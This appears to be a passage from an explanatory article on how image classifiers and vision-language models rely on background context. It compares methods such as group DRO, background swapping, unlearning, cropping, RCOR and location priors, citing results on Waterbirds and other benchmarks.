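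missed objects: share of "yes" with the companion − share of "yes" without it, when the object is present

invented objects: share of "yes" with the companion − share of "yes" without it, when the object is absent

A model biased toward answering "yes" would do so with and without reeds, so subtracting one rate from the other removes that bias. Hosseini and colleagues found both faults in several multimodal models. The models reported absent objects more than ten times as often when things that usually appear with those objects were present.

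Unlike every other test on natural photographs, the comparison for invented objects rules out the most serious rival explanations, because a duck that isn't there can't differ in pose, size or distance between the two sets of pictures. Some other explanations remain. The pond may contain a goose, or a duck so small that the labeller overlooked it, and both are more likely on a pond than in a car park. A careful tester would therefore check the "yes" answers by eye.

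False detections of animals matter for camera traps, because wind and rising heat trigger many empty pictures. Suppose a camera by a pond takes 10,000 empty pictures in a season. If a model reports a duck in 0.2% of them, the survey counts 20 ducks that were never there. If the water in the background raises that rate tenfold, the survey counts 200, and a biologist would be least likely to check them because ducks are expected at a pond.

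The models in both studies are much older than the frontier models of late 2026. Errors of every kind have become rarer, so for a current model it would be useful to know both the ratio of its error rates with and without the usual surroundings and the gap between them in percentage points.

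## Ways to remove the background's influence or control it

Depending on the task, a developer can either prevent a classifier from using the background or let it use the background only when that helps. If the classifier should identify birds by their bodies, water is not a relevant feature in the sense of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, and the developer should exclude it. But if a survey needs the most probable species, excluding the background discards evidence.

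When the correlation between object and background comes from the world, a developer who wants to remove the background's influence has to either train on data that are deliberately unrepresentative of the world or hide the background from the classifier.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest departure from the world is to count some photographs more than others in the average loss. The developer then needs a background label for every training photograph as well as its class. For the Waterbirds training set, either of these sets of weights would make the background useless for predicting the class:

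| Group | Images | Weight per image, four equal groups | Weight per image, class shares unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 0.27 |

Weighting the groups equally is common, but it raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, which can make a classifier predict "waterbird" too often. The weights in the last column avoid this. In both schemes, training depends heavily on the 56 waterbirds on land, which receive 25% of the total weight under equal weighting and 17% under the weights in the last column.

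Sagawa and colleagues used a method that adjusts the weights during training, called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It replaces the average loss over all photographs with the loss in the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of [average loss of f_θ on the photographs in g]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and g runs over the four combinations of bird and background. In practice, training keeps shifting weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. Because the objective uses the maximum, the developer doesn't need to know how common each group will be. If the loss is at most 0.3 in every group, it is at most 0.3 in any mixture of the groups. This guarantee doesn't cover backgrounds outside the four groups, such as snow.

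Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training photographs. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the largest group loss has little effect. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds images from 60.0% to 76.9%, but on the CelebA faces it stayed at 41.1%.

Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting every training photograph. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 84.6% with a far stronger penalty on large weights and 86.0% with early stopping. The same two measures lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3% and 6.7%, because a network that can't fit every photograph lowers its average loss most by misclassifying the rare ones. Under the strong penalty, group DRO's average accuracy was 96.6%, slightly below the standard network's 97.3%.

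Models also generalise worse on small groups. With group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of photographs in the group and C is a tunable constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

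Reweighting cannhelp a group that has no training images. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 atypical images from the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy with group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. With another method, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups, it fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. Both did worse than standard training, which still reached 33.4%.

### Swapping backgrounds during training

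A developer who lacks photographs with atypical backgrounds can make them. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 composites whose backgrounds came from random classes. On new composites made the same way, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs. The difference was 22.3 points when every background came from one particular wrong class. When given only backgrounds, the network trained on composites was right about 15% of the time, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. But it was less accurate than the other network on the original photographs.

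Part of the 17.3-point difference may come from the rough edges of cut-out objects, which only one of the two networks had seen in training. That network's nearly equal accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds is better evidence that it relies little on the background, since both kinds of composite have rough edges. Its lower accuracy on the original photographs could mean that it doesn't benefit from a fitting background, or that it does worse on uncut photographs because it was trained on cut-outs.

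Roder and Schweighofer's method from June 2026, AutoBackSwap, automates the swapping:

1. People mark the bird on a coarse grid in 287 of the 4,795 training images. A small network learns from these to mark the bird in all the others.
2. An image-filling program removes each bird and completes the scenery behind it.
3. During training, the program pastes randomly chosen birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, after resizing, shifting and rotating them.

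The method doesn't need background labels. It picks one of the two classes at random and takes the background from a photograph of that class. With an association strength of 95%, about half of the backgrounds chosen this way show water. This way of choosing backgrounds therefore relies on the correlation that the method is meant to counter.

Without any atypical images in the training set, AutoBackSwap reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 79.1% for the next best method, which used exact outlines of every bird. Including the atypical images raised AutoBackSwap's accuracy only to about 93%.

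These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because it trains on pasted birds and the Waterbirds test images are also pasted birds. Spawrious is a fairer test in this respect, since an image generator drew each dog and its landscape together. On Spawrious, AutoBackSwap ranked first or second among the trained models in 11 of 12 comparisons. But in the hardest setting, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.3%, compared with 51.3% for standard training.

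The method assumes that the foreground alone determines the class and that the small network can find it. Marking too little of the image as bird lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because pieces of duck stayed in the background and then appeared behind sparrows. Marking too much did little harm. The quality of the filled-in scenery mattered less, since filling each hole with the image's average colour lowered accuracy in the worst group by only about two points.

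AutoBackSwap can also put birds in impossible places, because it doesn't check whether the bird fits the scene. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps the scene and replaces the bird. An image generator first learns what distinguishes each class, then paints a landbird over the waterbird in a lake photograph. The new bird should fit the scene more naturally.

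Some of these paintings fail, so Yazdan Parast and colleagues filter them with the original, biased classifier. They keep a picture only if the classifier's confidence in the old class falls below its average for that class in training, and if the repainted area contributed enough to the change. The filter needs a classifier that already makes some use of the bird, because with one that used only the lake, it would reject even a perfect landbird.

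### Instructions and unlearning

The easiest remedy for a model that accepts instructions is to tell it to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer tried this with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Its accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group was 70.6% with the instruction and much lower without it.

The wording of an instruction affects how much it reduces a model's reliance on the background. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested models that name human actions in videos, using clips of people pasted onto the scene of a different action. A human-written instruction to consider only the person reduced the share of answers that matched the scene by 4.75 percentage points. They then had a language model propose instructions over 20 rounds and told it how well each had worked. The best of these reduced the share by 9.85 points.

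*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), published in August, changes the model itself. In its most successful version, the researchers build two sets of pictures for each object. For ducks, the "retain" set would show ducks without their usual surroundings, and the "forget" set would show ponds without ducks. The model has to answer whether the picture contains a duck, and further training minimises

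loss on the retain set + λ × penalty for answering "yes" on the forget set

where λ controls how strongly the model has to forget. The penalty depends on how confident the model is compared with its original state, so the pressure fades once a false "yes" has become much less likely than before. This limits the damage to the rest of the model.

The method directly targets invented objects, which are objects a model reports that aren't in the picture. On test pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings but not the object, the original model reported the object 56–65% of the time, and the treated models did so 12–23% of the time. To look for side effects, the researchers compared the answers of one tested model, LLaVA-1.6, before and after treatment on three benchmarks. Fewer than 1% of the answers changed from right to wrong. But all three benchmarks are about invented objects or misleading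 cues, so they probably include few pictures in which the background is the best evidence available.

On Waterbirds, unlearning raised a CLIP model's worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.6%, while its average accuracy stayed at about 91%. Ordinary further training on data derived from Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy to 77.1% but lowered the average to 81.3%. The main benefit of unlearning in this test was therefore that it preserved average accuracy.

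### Cropping and masking

The most direct method is to remove the background from the picture. Masking blanks out every pixel outside the object, while cropping keeps only a rectangle around it. Both need a detector to find the object in every new photograph, and the classifier can't recover anything the detector leaves out. Roder and Schweighofer prefer swapping backgrounds because it needs a detector only during training.

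Removing the background can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues masked everything except the person, accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. On the videos with swapped scenes, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 23.3%, and the share of answers that matched the scene fell from 23.4% to 2.1%. Accuracy was then nearly the same whether or not the original scene fit, but low in both cases. Part of the loss probably came from removing objects rather than scenery, since masking everything but a violinist also removes the violin.

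Zhou and colleagues then combined two networks, one that received the whole video and one that received only the person. With the context available again, accuracy on ordinary videos recovered to 52.2%, slightly above the original. But 20.4% of answers on the swapped videos still matched the scene, so most of the bias remained.

### Letting the more confident answer win

Janouskova and colleagues proposed a different combination in October 2025, called Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition (RCOR). It keeps the two answers separate until the end:

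1. A detector draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class, and gives each box an objectness score w.
2. A classifier labels the crop from each box with some confidence p. The program keeps the crop with the highest w × p.
3. A classifier also labels the whole image.
4. The program chooses between the two labels:

use the crop's label if w_crop × p_crop > w_top × p_whole; otherwise use the whole image's label

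Here w_top is the highest objectness score in the picture. If the chosen crop has that score, the weights cancel and the more confident answer is used. For example, if the crop of a mallard in a car park gives "mallard" with 95% confidence and the whole image gives "pigeon" with 60%, the answer is "mallard". If the bird is a blur on a lake, the crop may reach only 30% confidence, and the whole image's answer is used instead. A crop with a lower objectness score has to be more confident than the whole image for its answer to be used. With w_crop = 0.4 and w_top = 0.6, it needs 1.5 times the whole image's confidence.

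These are the accuracies for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny. For the dogs and fungi, the researchers trained one version of it on whole images and another on crops:

| Test pictures | Whole image | Crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
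| Spawrious, dogs in swapped landscapes | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| Hard ImageNet, objects closely tied to their surroundings | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| FungiTastic, species of fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |

RCOR recovers the accuracy lost by cropping, and on most of these tests it also keeps much of the improvement from cropping. On ordinary photographs, it beats using the whole image by only about one point, and Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain comes simply from combining two predictions.

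The Spawrious gain is less reliable than it looks, because accuracy on whole images varied a lot between saved versions of the same model. With a ResNet-50, the three figures were 80.9%, 96.4% and 91.9%. In both cases RCOR did worse than cropping alone. A classifier that has learned a shortcut can be very confident in a wrong answer when the background misleads it, and the rule then picks that answer.

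Cropping also makes the object larger, which may help regardless of the background. On CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds, cropping every photograph to its centre, without a detector, gained 5.1 points, compared with 6.0 for cropping around the animal. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop gained only 3.4 points, compared with 19.6 for cropping around the object. Finding the object therefore seems essential for ImageNet-A but matters little for CounterAnimal, where the animals already fill much of the frame.

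Janouskova and colleagues blame the losses on Hard ImageNet on poor boxes. To test this, they let the detector use the correct label when choosing a box. With a classifier trained on crops, accuracy on the crops rose from 72.3% to 80.9%, and RCOR reached 85.5%, higher than with the whole image alone. But the accuracy of the original classifier, trained on whole images, fell from 76.4% to 66.3% with the better boxes, perhaps because the poor boxes had included helpful scenery. Poor detection therefore explains only part of the losses, and the surroundings were valuable evidence for the original classifier.

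The loss on fungi also makes sense, because many species grow only in certain conditions, and photographs often show several specimens together, where a tight crop removes the others. Janouskova and colleagues mention both reasons, but add that the detector's boxes were cruder on this data set.

On Waterbirds, with corrected labels, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for the whole image, 92.1% for the crop and 91.4% for RCOR. It is tempting to rank all these methods by their Waterbirds scores, but their starting points are too different:

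| Method | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with early stopping | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| AutoBackSwap | 74.9% | about 93% |
| Unlearning, with CLIP | 44.9% | 79.6% |
| Cropping | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| RCOR | 88.5% | 91.4% |

Janouskova and colleagues' own ResNet-50 scored 88.5% on the corrected images, while a standard ResNet-50 they cite from earlier work scored 80.8% on the same images. This 7.7-point difference, presumably due to training details, is twice the gain from cropping.

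### Is it wrong to call context spurious?

Janouskova and colleagues argue that treating every frequent pairing of object and background as a harmful spurious correlation "ignores the important contribution of context to recognition". In one of their examples, a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, but the vegetation around it makes the species easier to recognise because spectacled bears eat mostly plants.

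They are right that such evidence is often useful, and that a method which always discards it will misclassify some pictures unnecessarily. But the objection doesn't affect the definition based on relevance, which calls habitat spurious only when the task rules it out as evidence.

Excluding the background also has a practical benefit, because a classifier that ignores it should be about as accurate in untested places as in tested ones, as long as the birds are equally visible. RCOR does not give this assurance, because it depends on the confidence of a classifier that may have learned a shortcut.

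Excluding the background also prevents circular reasoning, in which a classifier uses habitat to identify a species and its labels are then treated as independent evidence of where that species lives. Suppose biologists want to know whether mallards have started living in car parks, and they identify the birds with a classifier that treats car parks as evidence for pigeons. The classifier will label some of the mallards as pigeons, and the data will seem to show that mallards still avoid car parks.

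### Location and date as a separate term

Species-recognition programs can keep context apart from the image by using the coordinates and date of a photograph. *Geographic Location Encoding with Spherical Harmonics and Sinusoidal Representation Networks* (2023) combines the two by multiplying the image classifier's probability for each species by the probability of that species at the location. A developer could make the strength adjustable with an exponent β:

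score(species) = P(species | image) × P(species | location)^β

Suppose a photograph looks ten times as likely to show species A as species B, but B is 50 times as common in the area. At β = 1, B leads by 5 to 1. At β = 0.5, A leads by about 1.4 to 1, and at β = 0 the location has no effect. With the same image classifier, a project that searches for strays could use a low β and a routine survey could use a high one.

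*Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) applies the location term only after training, to a classifier that never received coordinates. It tests this approach on 282,974 photographs covering 39,444 species. Because the location term is separate from the classifier, a developer can remove or replace it without retraining the classifier. The image still contains the background pixels, so changing the location term controls only part of the context.

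A location term can correct errors that are hard to avoid using the image alone. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2019) describes a tortoise that the image classifier confused with the Texas tortoise, which lives in Texas and Mexico. Location and date resolved most such cases. But the method made results worse for a parrot that shares its range with the red-lored parrot. The training data had 38 observations of the red-lored parrot and 18 of the other species, so the location term favoured the red-lored parrot.

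The parrots show a flaw in plain multiplication. If two species have the same range, location should leave the odds between them unchanged. But a location term that reflects the number of observations favours one by 38 to 18, or about 2 to 1. Dividing by each species' overall share of the observations removes this advantage. Without that division, the program counts a species' frequency twice if the image classifier has also learned it.

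A similar problem arises when the classifier receives the habitat both in the image and as a written record. Janouskova and colleagues tested this with fungi. Adding a term for the recorded habitat raised accuracy by 3.8 points with whole images and 4.2 points with crops. A term for the month raised it by 1.7 and 1.8 points. They suggest that the added term helps more with crops because a crop contains less of the same information. However, the differences are small, and a term for the material on which the fungus grew helped more with whole images.

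### Relearning the background's meaning in a new place

A background can remain informative after its relationship to the label changes. In a city where most ducks live in car parks and many pigeons gather around ponds, water would be evidence against a duck. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) described how a classifier can learn the new relationship without labelled photographs from the new place.

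They distinguish stable features, whose relationship with the class is the same everywhere, from unstable ones. For birds, the body would be roughly stable and the background unstable. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier that uses only the body.
2. In the new place, use it to give every photograph a provisional label.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the provisional labels from the background alone.
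4. Correct its predictions for the errors in the provisional labels, then combine them with those of the body classifier.

The correction in the last step is

P(waterbird | background) = [P(provisional label "waterbird" | background) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of landbirds and waterbirds that received the correct provisional label. Suppose both are 85%, and that 29% of the birds in front of water in the new city have the provisional label "waterbird". The formula gives (0.29 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70 = 20%. Only a fifth of the birds in front of water there are waterbirds, and the program has found this out from imperfect labels.

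The program then combines the two kinds of evidence:

odds given both = odds given the body × odds given the background / overall odds

Plain multiplication by a location term omits the correction made by the last division. If both classes are equally common, the overall odds are 1. A bird in front of water that looks 80% likely to be a waterbird has odds of 4 before location is considered. In a city where 20% of birds in front of water are waterbirds, the odds become 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the probability is 50%. At a lake where 90% of birds in front of water are waterbirds, the odds become 4 × 9 = 36, so the probability is about 97%.

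Eastwood and colleagues proved that this procedure approaches the best possible classifier as the number of unlabelled photographs grows. A body classifier only slightly better than chance is enough, but it needs many more photographs. In a test with coloured digits, shape indicated the class 75% of the time, and the relationship between colour and class changed between training and testing. Standard training reached 27.9% accuracy, the classifier that used only stable features 70.6%, and the full method 88.1%. On pictures of objects in four styles, such as photographs and sketches, the adaptation raised accuracy by two to three percentage points.

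The method's conditions are demanding. The body classifier's confidence has to be accurate, which Eastwood and colleagues consider perhaps the greatest challenge in practice, and body and background have to be independent within each class. Water that hides a duck's feet violates the second condition, although the method still worked in one artificial test that did not meet it. A blurred body also isn't strictly a stable feature, because the probability that a blur is a duck depends on how common ducks are in the area.

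### Choosing between exclusion and control

If the task does not allow habitat as evidence, the developer should exclude the background even where its association with the animal is strong, and accept a lower average accuracy. The best method depends on the available data. Group DRO is a reasonable choice when the photographs have background labels and include enough atypical examples. Swapping backgrounds is better when such examples are missing. Cropping works well when a reliable detector is available, particularly if the animals are small, because it also enlarges them.

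If the task allows the classifier to use habitat, and the classifier will work at the sites where its training photographs come from, few methods do better than ordinary training on a representative sample. In the worked example with clear and blurred birds, the rule that used the background made fewer errors as long as the association strength stayed above 70%, so removing the background in that range would only add errors.

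The choice is difficult when a task allows the classifier to use habitat but the association between animal and habitat may have changed where the classifier will be used. If the developer has a large set of unlabelled photographs from the new place, the method of Eastwood and colleagues is worth trying. Otherwise, the developer has to guess what share of the pictures will be atypical. With a classifier trained on crops, RCOR scored 1.8 points more than cropping alone on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 6.1 points less on ImageNet-A. As a rough guide, cropping alone would be better if more than about 23% of the pictures were as difficult as those in ImageNet-A. That share seems high for most surveys, but a search for escaped or stray animals could exceed it.

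Developers who are unsure whether to use background information can start with a classifier that ignores the background and add habitat or location as a separate term. They can then test each part on its own and set the added term to zero if it makes predictions worse in a new place.
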